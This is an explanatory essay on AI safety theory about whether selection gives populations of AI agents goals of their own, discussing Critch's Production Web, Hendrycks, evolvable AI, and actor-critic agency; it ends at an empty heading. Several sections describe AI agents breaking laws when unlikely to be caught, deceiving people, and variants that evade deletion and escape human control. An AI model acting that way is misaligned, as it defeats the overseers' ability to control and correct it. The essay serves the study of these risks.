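# Can a selected population of AI agents pursue a goal that none of its members has?

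## What selection, scoring and goals mean here

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population of AI agents that happens because some variants leave more copies or last longer than others. Anyone who runs many agents can start it by copying those that score well and dropping those that score badly. Selection can move a population far in one direction without any member intending it, an idea familiar in biology and economics. People who agree about this mechanism still disagree about whether the population then has a goal of its own.

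*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) gives a small, clean example of selection. Twenty agents answer arithmetic problems for simulated money. All run on the same large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to write more of it), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differ only in their system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each problem. Each agent starts with 1000 units of currency, and its balance rises or falls every round. An agent whose balance drops below zero is bankrupt and leaves the population. To replace it, a program picks a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors, has the model reword the parent's prompt, and starts a new agent with the reworded version. Nobody tells the agents what earns money, or that they can go bankrupt.

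An agent here is a system that acts on its surroundings according to a policy, which is the learned or written rule it uses to turn what it observes into actions. In the arithmetic market, the policy is the model plus the prompt, which together turn a problem into an answer after a varying amount of working. An agent need not want anything, so a thermostat would qualify. Some researchers use the word more strictly. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tend to reserve it for more autonomous and goal-directed systems. That definition would be awkward here, because part of the question is whether there are any goals at all.

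The scoring rule is whatever determines which members stay and which leave copies. In one version of the market, any answer earns 100 units and a wrong one brings a fine of 500, so an agent that gets every problem wrong loses 400 a round and is out by the third. Fitness is the expected number of copies that a member leaves under the scoring rule. It can differ from the member's bank balance, because the five most profitable agents all have the same chance of being copied in a round and the rest leave no copies. If no agent goes bankrupt, none reproduces, so a market of solvent agents stops changing.

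### Lewontin's three conditions

A population with scores and copying changes in this way only under certain conditions. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) listed three in *The Units of Selection*, in a summary that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited. Members must differ from one another (variation), different variants must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation), and how much parents contribute to later generations must correlate with how much their offspring do (heredity). While all three conditions hold, the population will change.

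Pilgrim and colleagues designed their market to meet the conditions for selection, and removing each condition shows what it does. If all twenty agents had the same prompt and it were copied exactly, bankruptcy would be a matter of luck, and every replacement would be identical to the agent it replaced. If each new prompt were written from scratch instead of reworded from a parent's, bankruptcy would still remove bad agents, but no round could build on the improvements of the last. If agents were removed at random and parents were chosen at random, the market would become a neutral control, in which prompts are still copied and varied but no variant has an advantage. The prompts may still change in a neutral run, either by chance (biologists call this drift) or because the model that rewords them has a bias, such as a tendency to make every prompt a little longer. Without such a control,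 it is easy to mistake a bias in the copying for selection.

Lewontin's conditions don't require any particular mechanism of inheritance. He counted cultural transmission as well as genes, so a paragraph of English that one agent passes to another can count as inheritance. The members also don't have to compete for anything scarce. Two bacterial strains with more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster. Lewontin also pointed out that the "individuals" can themselves be populations, in which case some groups spread by displacing others, which may die out. A company that kept its best team of agents and scrapped the others would be selecting teams, and what makes a team successful may differ from what makes an agent successful within it.

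The conditions are general, but they do not establish that any particular population meets them. *Evolution and Natural Selection* treats Lewontin's 1985 restatement of them as a conditional, unlike Darwin's own summary, which makes claims about actual species. This distinction matters for AI systems. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems in the wild will eventually satisfy the conditions, but Pilgrim and colleagues note that it remains uncertain when and how that would happen, and therefore how near or serious the threat is.

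Some processes that people loosely call evolution are not selection in this sense. In the bidding arena of Zonghao Ying and colleagues (2026), agents review their performance and rewrite their own instructions. This is closer to learning, because the agents themselves change rather than the mix of agents. Hammond and colleagues use "selection pressure" broadly enough to include gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. The narrower usage is better for this question because, if training gives an agent a goal, a member of the population has that goal and its origin is clear.

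### Customers, judges and opponents

Scores can come from quite different places, and this affects what spreads.

The simplest source is a customer who pays for work. The arithmetic market is a simplified case in which a fixed formula replaces the customers and the agents don't trade or talk with one another. Outside the laboratory, the nearest equivalent is probably a developer or user who tries an agent and replaces it with another based on its performance. Hammond and colleagues think this pressure could become more relevant in future. An agent's earnings from this source depend on its own output, at least as far as the customer can check it. Its fitness may still depend on the other agents, because a mediocre agent can rank among the five most profitable if the rest are worse.

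A judge, such as a person, an audience or another AI system, can do the scoring instead, by critiquing or voting. The score is then an opinion about the output rather than a measurement of it. Batu El and James Zou (2025), for example, trained agents to win an audience's approval, although they used that approval to adjust the models, not to choose which ones to copy. An agent can score well by being good at the task or by being good at pleasing the judge, and the same score produces the same number of copies either way.

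A member's score can also be its payoff from a game with other members. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had language models play a repeated donor game, in which a player can give up some resources so that another player gains. After each generation, the top half of the agents survived, and new agents devised their strategies with advice from the survivors. How well a generous strategy does in such a game depends on the other players.

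"Scoring by peers" covers games of this sort and judging by members of the population. In both, a member's score depends on what other members do or judge. A variant's fitness then usually changes as other variants become common or rare, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) recounts the classic case, R. A. Fisher's explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. Fisher measured fitness by the expected number of grandchildren. Whichever sex is rarer has the higher fitness, so the population settles at equal numbers. Lewontin thought that dependence on the make-up of the population was common and might even be the rule.

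### The replicator equation

The replicator equation is the standard way to predict from fitness how a population will change. In this equation, a variant's share of the population grows in proportion to its fitness minus the population's mean fitness, so the share rises if the variant is fitter than average and falls if it is less fit.

For a population that changes in discrete rounds, write p for a variant's share, W for its fitness and W̄ for the mean fitness of the whole population (each variant's fitness, weighted by its share). The share in the next round, p′, is

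p′ = p × W / W̄

and a little rearranging gives the change in share:

p′ − p = p × (W − W̄) / W̄

Suppose two variants each make up half the population and have constant fitnesses of 2 and 1. The mean fitness is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The fitter variant's new share is 0.5 × 2 / 1.5, or about 67%, and the other variant's share drops to about 33%. Counting copies gives the same result. If ten agents leave two copies each and ten leave one each, there are thirty copies, of which twenty are of the fitter variant.

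Another round changes the shares to 80/20, and the one after that to 89/11. The ratio between the variants doubles every round, so a variant with this advantage would need only fourteen rounds to go from 1% of the population to 99%. The mean rises from 1.5 to 1.67 to 1.8. As it approaches 2, the leading variant gains less each round, because it already makes up most of the population.

When the changes from one round to the next are small, a differential equation serves as an approximation:

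dp/dt = p × (W − W̄)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this continuous version to Taylor and Jonker (1978) and Zeeman (1979), and keeps the division by W̄. Leaving it out, as *Density games* does, alters the speed of change but not its direction, since every variant has the same divisor. *Ecological theatre and the evolutionary game* derives the equation from plain growth, which makes it clearer why the mean appears. If the number of each variant grows at its own rate, the population as a whole grows at the average of those rates, and a variant's share can rise only if its numbers grow faster than that average. Subtracting the mean keeps the shares adding up to one.

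Lewontin described an experiment that closely resembles the worked example. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it, and occasional copying mistakes produced mutants. In the presence of a chemical that slows the copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. If the two start at equal shares, then by the time the ordinary kind has doubled once, the mutant has doubled slightly more than twice and makes up about 67% of the RNA. Without the chemical, both kinds doubled every 1.0 minutes, so neither would have gained on the other. The mutant's greater fitness therefore depended on the chemical.

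The equation leaves out new variants and chance, which both matter for AI agents. In the arithmetic market, every replacement brings a prompt that nobody has tried before. The equation ignores chance because it assumes a very large population. With twenty agents, a predicted share of 67% means about thirteen agents, but luck can easily make it eleven or sixteen. The example keeps fitnesses constant only for convenience. The equation also holds if W changes with the shares, as it does under most scoring by peers, but mean fitness is then no longer guaranteed to rise.

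### Moving towards an outcome, and having a goal

Asking whether a selected population pursues a goal combines two separate questions. The first is whether the population moves reliably towards some outcome, and the second is whether doing so means it has a goal.

Reliable movement is fairly easy to test for by running the population many times and checking whether it keeps ending up in about the same place, and whether neutral controls end up somewhere else. But passing this test doesn't show whether the population has a goal. Spiegelman's RNA reliably became resistant, though hardly anyone would say it wanted to resist anything. It is also common to have a goal without moving towards it. For example, a person can spend ten years wanting to give up smoking and be no closer at the end.

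It is also hard to say which outcome counts as the goal. When Pilgrim and colleagues charged their agents for the length of their answers, the answers became shorter and accuracy collapsed, although no price was attached to accuracy. If reliable movement toward an outcome were enough for a goal, that population would seem to have had the goal of getting sums wrong. Most people would resist that description. They might say that nothing in the market depended on the errors, or that the errors would have gone away if short answers had been just as accurate. Both reasons appeal to something more than movement toward an outcome.

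An individual goal is an outcome that a single member represents or is instructed to seek, and that it adjusts its actions to achieve. A system-level goal is an outcome that the population as a whole moves towards, and that predicts the population's behaviour when treated as its goal. A population could have a system-level goal in this sense without wanting anything as a person does. Tests for that fuller kind of wanting have to measure more than where the population ends up.

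There are broadly three views about what it means for a selected population to move towards an outcome. The first is that selection gives the population a goal of its own, which is the outcome the scoring rule drives it towards, even if no member represents that outcome. Pilgrim and colleagues come close to this view when they describe selection as an optimisation process above the level of the individual agent, though they stop short of calling the result a goal. The second, which Hammond and colleagues take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a group has a goal when treating it as though it had one helps to predict what it does, as with a termite colony building its mound. The third is that neither the selected AI systems nor the population they form has any desires, and a variant spreads because people or markets copy it.

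## The view that selection itself supplies the goal

Economists faced a version of this question long before AI agents existed. Standard theory predicts what firms do by assuming that they maximise profit, but managers can't see the future and often don't know which decision would earn the most. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that they don't need to know. Firms that happen to make money stay open, firms that lose money close, and others imitate whatever the survivors seem to be doing. Eventually, most firms in the industry have habits that suit the market, and from outside they look as if someone had steered them towards profit.

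Alchian compared firms to thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, and before long the only cars still moving are on that road. Anyone who knows where the petrol is can predict this without knowing anything about the drivers. If the stations were on a different road, the prediction would change, although the drivers would be just as ignorant.

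Selection of this kind gives an industry a direction that nobody intended, but only within limits. Alchian's firms need to make a profit to survive, but not the largest possible profit. A wasteful firm can last for decades if its rivals are wasteful too. Similarly, mediocre agents survived in the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues as long as they were solvent. Selection also can't preserve what nobody has tried, so all the traffic would have stopped if every driver had happened to choose a road without petrol.

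### Processes that survive a change of members

Alchian explained how an outcome can come about without anyone aiming at it. People usually also expect a system with a goal to get back on course after a disturbance. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described processes with this property. He calls a process robust and agent-agnostic if it tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is at the front. It can even be easier to persuade the whole group not to go to the restaurant than to persuade one member.

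His main example is a story about companies, the Production Web. It begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology companies turn it into software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers soon find the software can do nearly all their work. Companies that hold back start to fall behind, so they come under pressure to automate too. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster. They increasingly trade materials, property, construction and utilities with one another, until they can run without input from other companies. One of them develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

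Up to this point, goods are plentiful and very cheap, so a lawyer would struggle to show harm to consumers. But the companies have switched to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, and regulators can no longer follow what they are doing. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended to shut down, and too many basic needs depend on them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run short, and humanity dies out.

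No company in the story aims at this. Critch describes each company's objective as, loosely, maximising production in its own sector. A company's true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, which training tuned to whatever was productive early in the boom. At every step, competition preserves the faster and cheaper way of producing things. A company that kept its human managers would lose business to one that didn't. If a government closed the most aggressive company, its customers would presumably go to another that does much the same. Critch therefore thinks aligning or shutting down a particular company would not be enough.

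Critch retells the story with the parts rearranged, and it ends the same way each time. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules relax them when they see laxer countries booming. Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop, a process that corrects departures from its course, because it keeps eliminating slower ways of producing things whatever order the changes come in.

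An author can give every version of a story the same ending, so the retellings show what robustness would look like but are not evidence that real economies have it. One reader who greatly admired Critch's post objected that nearly all the scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can be inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a change they dislike.

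Critch's category also includes cases without selection. In another of his stories, two countries set up systems that retaliate automatically against any perceived attack, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. Nobody in that story copies successful agents or drops unsuccessful ones. He also chose not to treat the processes themselves as agents, because he thought this would cause more confusion than it was worth. Someone who holds that selection gives a population a goal is therefore claiming more than he did.

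### Would a company that served its owners lose?

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (roughly, getting AI systems to do what their users want), replied in the comments on the post. He accepted that competition makes firms produce a great deal. But he argued that a firm whose AI systems were aligned with its shareholders could automate just as fully, trade just as quickly, and hand the proceeds to the shareholders. The market rewards a firm for producing, whether the firm values production for its own sake or its owners want the money. So Christiano asked when the owners would stop benefiting, and whose decisions would cause that. If the automated managers had stopped serving the owners, that looked to him like an ordinary failure to align individual systems.

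Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets regularly with its board to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them, even if it warns that its decisions will then fit their wishes less well. Other companies' boards do the same. Each board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, so together they give up control that none of them wanted to lose. Critch concluded that a new researcher worried about extinction would do more good by studying how AI-run companies and countries could reach agreements than by working on the alignment of single systems.

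Christiano disagreed. To him, a system that satisfies its board with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. He also thought that serving human ends is too small a disadvantage for competition to have much effect. For example, he estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99% would lose about half their share of the economy by the time it had grown 10,000-fold.

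A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the cost. Suppose that everyone earns the same return, so that a person's wealth grows at a rate proportional to their savings rate s, and the whole economy grows at a rate proportional to the average savings rate S. By the time the economy has grown by a factor G, the person's share of it has changed by a factor of

G^(s/S − 1)

With s = 0.95, S = 0.99 and G = 10,000, this comes to about 0.69. The share falls by less than a third, an even smaller loss than Christiano's estimate. If regular meetings with a human board instead halve a company's rate of growth, the exponent becomes −0.5, and the company has 1% of its original share by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

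Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could still bring a real advantage early on, while several powers were racing to build advanced AI. Christiano asked why people who care only about power would outcompete people who care about human flourishing but also invest to gain influence. Critch replied that those who care about human flourishing would often find it easiest to copy the power-seekers' methods or invest in them, which would spread those methods. Christiano still wanted to know what had made those methods better at gaining influence in the first place, and the question remained open.

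Carl Shulman, another commenter, doubted that governments would fail to intervene. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for roughly two-fifths of the world economy, and they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than imminent extinction. These governments could force a slowdown if their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them. Critch put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology until humanity died out this century.

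Christiano's objection matters for the question of goals even if Critch is right about the costs, because it separates what competition makes firms do from what happens to their output. If aligned firms and indifferent firms produce equally well, selection doesn't change the mix of the two. The population would move towards more production, but selection wouldn't determine whether people prospered or died out.

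### Hendrycks's argument about AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) gave an early version of the argument specific to AI systems. He thinks we can predict some of their traits without knowing how anyone will build them, just as people predicted eclipses without fully understanding gravity. Companies will adapt AI agents to many tasks and give them different limits, which supplies the variation. They will copy the designs that do well, so successful traits carry over, and some designs will spread while others disappear.

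The argument's first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise decide which systems survive. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He accepts that evolution sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants, but argues that AI development is not such a case. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Some developers may well build altruistic agents, but he expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

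Hendrycks's clearest example is about the limits companies set on their agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and a few more, so Hendrycks expects it to do better in general. The size of its advantage depends on enforcement. Suppose that breaking a rule earns an extra 10 units and getting caught brings a fine of 100. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the expected fine is 5, so breaking the rule gains 5 on average. If the chance is 20%, the expected fine is 20, so breaking the rule loses 10 on average. An agent that worked this out would obey the rule and have no advantage over the scrupulous one. Regulators and customers can therefore change which agents spread by changing what they detect and punish. Hendrycks proposes institutions that encourage cooperation and constraints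 on what agents can do.

The word "selfish" can mean two things in this argument. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* concludes that the agents will have no motivation to cooperate with humans, which is a claim about what individual members want. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses the word for traits that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. Under that definition, an AI is selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret, which it could do with no motive beyond finishing its task. The view that selection supplies the goal requires only this broader sense, in which a trait can spread at people's expense without any member intending it.

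### Evolvable AI under breeders and in the wild

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, developed the case further in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They use the term "evolvable AI" for AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter about the paper by Rana and Singh (2026), lists replication, heredity, variation and selection as the requirements for such systems. Müller and his co-authors think current trends could soon bring these together. Developers already use evolutionary search to find better prompts and models, and they are working on agents that reward and deploy themselves.

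AI could also evolve faster than living things. A bacterium can pick up a useful gene from another bacterium without needing the right mutation itself. According to Stuff, a South African technology site, the authors suggest that a language model might predict which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find the code for them and add it to itself. AI systems could also pass on what they have learned, which animals can't do through their genes.

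The paper distinguishes two settings. In breeder scenarios, humans set the criteria and control which systems reproduce, as a farmer does with cattle. The arithmetic market belongs here, because the researchers chose the payments and their program made every copy. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Survival and copying are then the only criteria. Müller and colleagues expect cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation here, and note that selfish replication has reliably produced such behaviour even in very simple systems. That evidence is most relevant to populations in which only copying counts. An agent that also had to satisfy paying customers would be selected on different criteria, although it might meet them by deceiving the customers.

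Thousands of years of breeding have made farm animals easier to control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives a reason to doubt that breeding would do the same for AI. Farmers selected traits, such as milk yield, that had no effect on their control over the animals' reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a more capable system may be better at deceiving people and escaping their control. A breeder who selects for ability could therefore also select for loss of control without intending to.

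The authors also warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help a system escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose overseers delete 50% of ordinary unauthorised copies but only 40% of the copies of a variant that is slightly harder to detect. For every 50 ordinary copies that survive, 60 of the variant's do, so the variant is 1.2 times as fit. If the overseers delete 90% of ordinary copies and 80% of the variant's, it is twice as fit. At 99% and 89%, it is eleven times as fit. Stricter control therefore gives a larger relative advantage to the few systems that evade it. But it also leaves far fewer unauthorised copies in which such a variant could arise, so strict control may still be much safer than lax control. The authors themselves recommend that control over reproduction be centralised and complete.

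Scholars disagree about how close AI is to the ecosystem scenario. The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that AI can evolve but argues, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that the danger depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) maintain that even breeding under human control can go wrong. Rana and Singh find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but want measurable thresholds for when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need special controls. Real cases may well be mixed. For example, a company could decide which agents to offer while customers decide which to keep, and nobody might be choosing the overall result.

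### Which values would competition favour?

If selection can set a direction, it need not be the one Hendrycks fears. The AI researcher Beren Millidge took up this question in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He started from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, in which unrestrained competition gradually destroys everything people value. In the AI version of this worry, agents multiply until resources run short, and any agent that spends effort on something other than growth loses out. The survivors all end up much alike, devoted to acquiring power and copying themselves.

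Millidge pointed out that plankton compete severely in a fairly uniform ocean and are still very diverse. An organism has a limited energy budget, so it can't be the best at everything, and each new species creates openings for others. When a species becomes very common, others also face more pressure to evolve ways of countering it. He thinks human values came out of the same kind of competition. Kindness and friendship help people cooperate, and anger helps them punish cheaters. Alexander attributes the survival of values to slack, meaning some relief from competition. Millidge thinks that slack mostly leads to random drift, and that values last because they are useful.

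He doesn't claim that competition always has this effect. It favours cooperation if agents have roughly equal power, can gain from dealing with each other, and remember how others have behaved. To see why memory matters, suppose two agents get 3 points each per round when both cooperate and 1 each when neither does. An agent who cheats a cooperative partner gets 5. If they meet once, cheating earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If they meet ten times, and the partner stops cooperating for good once cheated, steady cooperation earns 30 and cheating from the start earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. Selection on total points would favour cheats in the first case and cooperators in the second, even if the same agents were available in both.

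AI systems might not meet Millidge's conditions. One agent could become so powerful that it didn't need allies. Agents might merge instead of trading, or they might be able to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them and so not need general rules such as "don't steal". But they might also be able to read one another's code, which would make deception much harder than among humans.

Some readers of the talk doubted that this would help people even if it worked. Machines might develop trust, reputations and alliances among themselves and leave humans out. One reader compared this to a world containing only corporations, which would be dead even if the corporations kept their agreements. Another thought that people's habit of cooperating even when it doesn't benefit them would leave them open to exploitation by selfish agents that copy themselves quickly. Millidge may therefore be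 right that competition favours cooperation in many settings, but that cooperation might not include humans.

Millidge also speculated that cooperating AIs might combine into much larger minds. A mind that wanted only paperclips would have trouble attracting members that didn't care about paperclips, so he expects a combined mind to have some combination of its members' values. This collective goal would come from values the members already had and bargained over, whereas Alchian's travellers contributed only their choice of road.

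### Changing the members and changing the rule

Anyone who thinks that selection supplies a population's goal has to show that different starting members end up in about the same place under the same scoring rule. They also have to show that changing the rule leads the same starting members somewhere else.

A better test than replacing one member would be to restart the population with different prompts, or with a different company's language model, and see whether it reached the same outcome. If only one member is replaced, the others may carry on as before. If the outcome appeared with only one model, a tendency of that model would probably explain it. The new members would still have to differ enough from one another for selection to favor some over others. The test would also need a neutral control, to rule out a bias in the copying.

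The second requirement rules out cases that pass the first too easily. Critch's walkers get to the restaurant whoever is leading, and a new walker who joined them would probably get there too. But they go because they all want dinner, not because a scoring rule sends them there, and someone would have to change their minds to change where they end up. The group is robust, but its members already have its goal. By contrast, moving the petrol in Alchian's example changes which road still has traffic, while changing the drivers makes no difference.

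The second requirement is much harder to check in an ecosystem scenario, because nobody sets the rule and so nobody can easily change it. Researchers can vary the conditions in a simulation, but then they have to argue that the simulation resembles the open environment in the ways that matter.

The same two requirements apply to the disagreement between Critch and Christiano. Critch wants to reduce competitive pressure and help companies deal with each other more cooperatively, which amounts to changing the scoring rule. Christiano wants to align each system with the people it serves, which changes the members. If aligning the systems kept people in control while competition stayed as fierce as before, the loss of control in the Production Web would have come from its members. If well-aligned companies still lost control one after another until someone eased the competition, that would be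 good evidence that the direction came from selection.

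## The view that a group is an agent when treating it as one predicts it

If we treat Critch's walkers as a single agent heading for a restaurant, we can predict quite well what the group will do. For example, we can predict that it will take another street if roadworks block the usual one. On the second view, this is enough for the group to have a goal, and where the goal came from is a separate question.

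The view rests on what Dennett called the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting an object's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. One works out what the object ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For most people, this is the only practical way to predict a chess program's moves. They couldn't follow its calculations, but they can assume that it wants to win and will find a good move. Dennett held that beliefs are real, but that we can confirm that something has them only by seeing how well this strategy works.

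### Emergent capabilities and emergent goals

Hammond and colleagues apply this standard to groups such as a termite colony. Supposing that the colony wants to build a mound may let us predict a great deal about it, but it would be unreasonable to suppose the same of a single termite.

They distinguish a group's emergent goals from its emergent capabilities. Building a mound is a capability that a termite colony has and a lone termite lacks. A goal is what the group tends towards, whether or not it can get there. In one of their examples, three systems that separately plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals might together design dangerous compounds that none of them could design alone. That would be a new capability, but the only goal involved might be that of the chemist who connected them.

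Hammond and colleagues illustrate an emergent goal with a group of moderation bots on a large social network. Each bot is programmed to increase engagement or to filter out content that users dislike. Together, the bots might subtly but systematically shift users' political views. Hammond and colleagues also suggest that a group could come to seek power or preserve itself because doing so helps the group, even if it helps no individual member. For instance, agents that depend on one another to finish a task might act to keep the whole group running.

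They acknowledge that this is speculative. Writing in early 2025, they knew of simple termite-inspired robots that build large structures without central control, but they knew of no collective agency among advanced AI agents. They also warn that methods for finding goals inside a single model may not work for a group, which is a practical reason to look at the group's behaviour instead.

### An actor and a critic

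A standard design in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from numerical rewards, shows how a pair can pursue something that neither part is scored on. One program, the actor, chooses an action. Another, the critic, predicts the reward for each available action. The actor's score is the critic's prediction for the action it chose. The critic's score depends on how accurate that prediction turns out to be:

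critic's score = −(reward − prediction)²

Suppose there are two actions, left and right, with rewards of 1 and 3. A critic that has learned this predicts 1 for left and 3 for right, so the actor chooses right and the pair collects 3. The critic's score is then 0, the best possible. It would also be 0 if the actor chose left and collected 1 as predicted, so the critic's score doesn't favour a high reward. The actor's score doesn't depend on the reward either. If the critic wrongly predicted 10 for left, the actor would score higher by choosing left.

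Suppose we now swap the rewards, so that left gives 3 and right gives 1, without signalling the change to either program. Suppose also that the actor tries both actions in every round before choosing one, and that the critic moves its prediction for each action halfway towards the latest reward for that action.

| Stage | Prediction for left | Prediction for right | Actor's preferred action | Reward for that action |
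|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 1 | 3 | right | 3 |
| Just after the swap | 1 | 3 | right | 1 |
| After one round | 2 | 2 | no preference | 3 or 1 |
| After two rounds | 2.5 | 1.5 | left | 3 |
| After three rounds | 2.75 | 1.25 | left | 3 |

The pair has followed the higher reward from right to left. Someone who assumed that the pair wanted reward would have predicted this move, but not how long it would take.

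Without the trials, the actor would always take its preferred action. The prediction for right would drop from 3 to 2, then 1.5, then 1.25, approaching 1 without falling below it. The prediction for left would stay at 1, because the critic would get no new results from left. The actor would therefore keep choosing right indefinitely, even though left had improved.

Suppose instead that someone freezes the critic just before the swap, so its predictions stay at 1 and 3. The actor keeps choosing right because its own score for doing so is still 3, the highest available, even though the reward is now 1. The pair no longer pursues reward, though the actor still pursues the critic's predictions. Freezing the actor instead would also stop the pair from pursuing reward. The critic would learn that left now gives more reward, but the actor wouldn't change its choices in response.

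### Changing the world to find the agent

Freezing one part and changing another is close to the method used in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as anything could, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

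This is a much narrower sense of "agent" than the one in which anything with a policy counts. A thermostat doesn't qualify on its own, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does qualify. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned through reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has ended, whereas the training process is. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

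The method can also distinguish what an agent pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means. For example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares, with a 90% chance that there is cheese on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. The mouse moves the way it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. Choosing right gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30, so it chooses right. If it knew that it would slip 75% of the time, it would choose left. But if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice. The mouse therefore cares about its position only as a means to cheese.

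The same test helps when it is hard to tell which outcome is the goal. To find out whether the moderation bots were pursuing political change, someone could alter the network so that users' political views no longer affected engagement. If the bots then stopped shifting those views, the shift was at most a means to engagement. In the arithmetic market, when Pilgrim and colleagues charged for length, changing the charge should have changed which prompts spread, while changing which answers were correct should have made no difference, provided the answers cost the same to produce. If so, the wrong answers were a side effect and not a goal.

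The method identifies the actor and the critic as two agents with different goals. The critic responds to a change in how the actor's actions lead to rewards, because it needs to predict accurately, but the actor doesn't respond if the critic stays fixed. In 2019, Christiano had pointed out that a reasonable-looking diagram of such a system, treating only the critic as an agent, implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, which is plainly wrong. Kenton and colleagues replied that the correct diagram contains two agents, and that a coarser diagram with one reward-seeking agent is also accurate. They didn't explain why the coarser diagram is accurate.

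### Parts with different objectives

Christiano argues in *On heterogeneous objectives*, an essay on Arbital, that a system whose parts have different objectives need not have any explicitly defined goal. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that anyone who can't achieve a goal safely with one AI shouldn't imagine they can do it with two or more.

Christiano's simplest example is a generative adversarial network. One part produces samples, such as pictures, and another tries to distinguish them from the real examples in the training data. In theory, the contest settles when the samples have the same distribution as the real examples, but no actual system gets that far. Christiano's best description of an actual system is that it produces samples it can't distinguish from the training data, which only restates the rules of the contest. He thinks a better understanding of the system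 would probably not reveal a simple overall objective. A self-driving car is similar, since it has separate components for vision, control and route planning, and no precise definition of good driving.

On the predictive view, a group can work reliably without being a collective agent. If the shortest useful account of what it does is a list of its parts and their objectives, treating it as one agent adds nothing. The actor and the critic together do count as one agent, because "it seeks reward" is shorter than a description of both programs and predicts nearly as much.

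Christiano also considered how parts with separate objectives might come to act together. In his example, two agents can each steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns the thief 1 point. If the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 points and the other agent earns 1. On any single day, each agent does best to interfere, which would prevent the thefts. But if they meet every day, each can adopt a policy of interfering only if the other interfered the day before. Both then steal a cookie every day, and an observer could predict the pair well by treating it as one agent that wants cookies.

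He doubted that ordinary training would lead to this. Under suitable mathematical conditions, gradient descent finds a policy that does about as well as any fixed alternative would have done in the situations that arose. A policy that let the other agent steal today in the hope of better treatment tomorrow would score lower than one that took the point. This reasoning doesn't cover a population in which agents leave copies according to their total score over many days. Selection can then favour cooperators, as Millidge expects among agents that remember one another. So whether separate parts come to act as one may depend on whether they are scored on single actions or long-run totals.

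### When one agent can stand in for several

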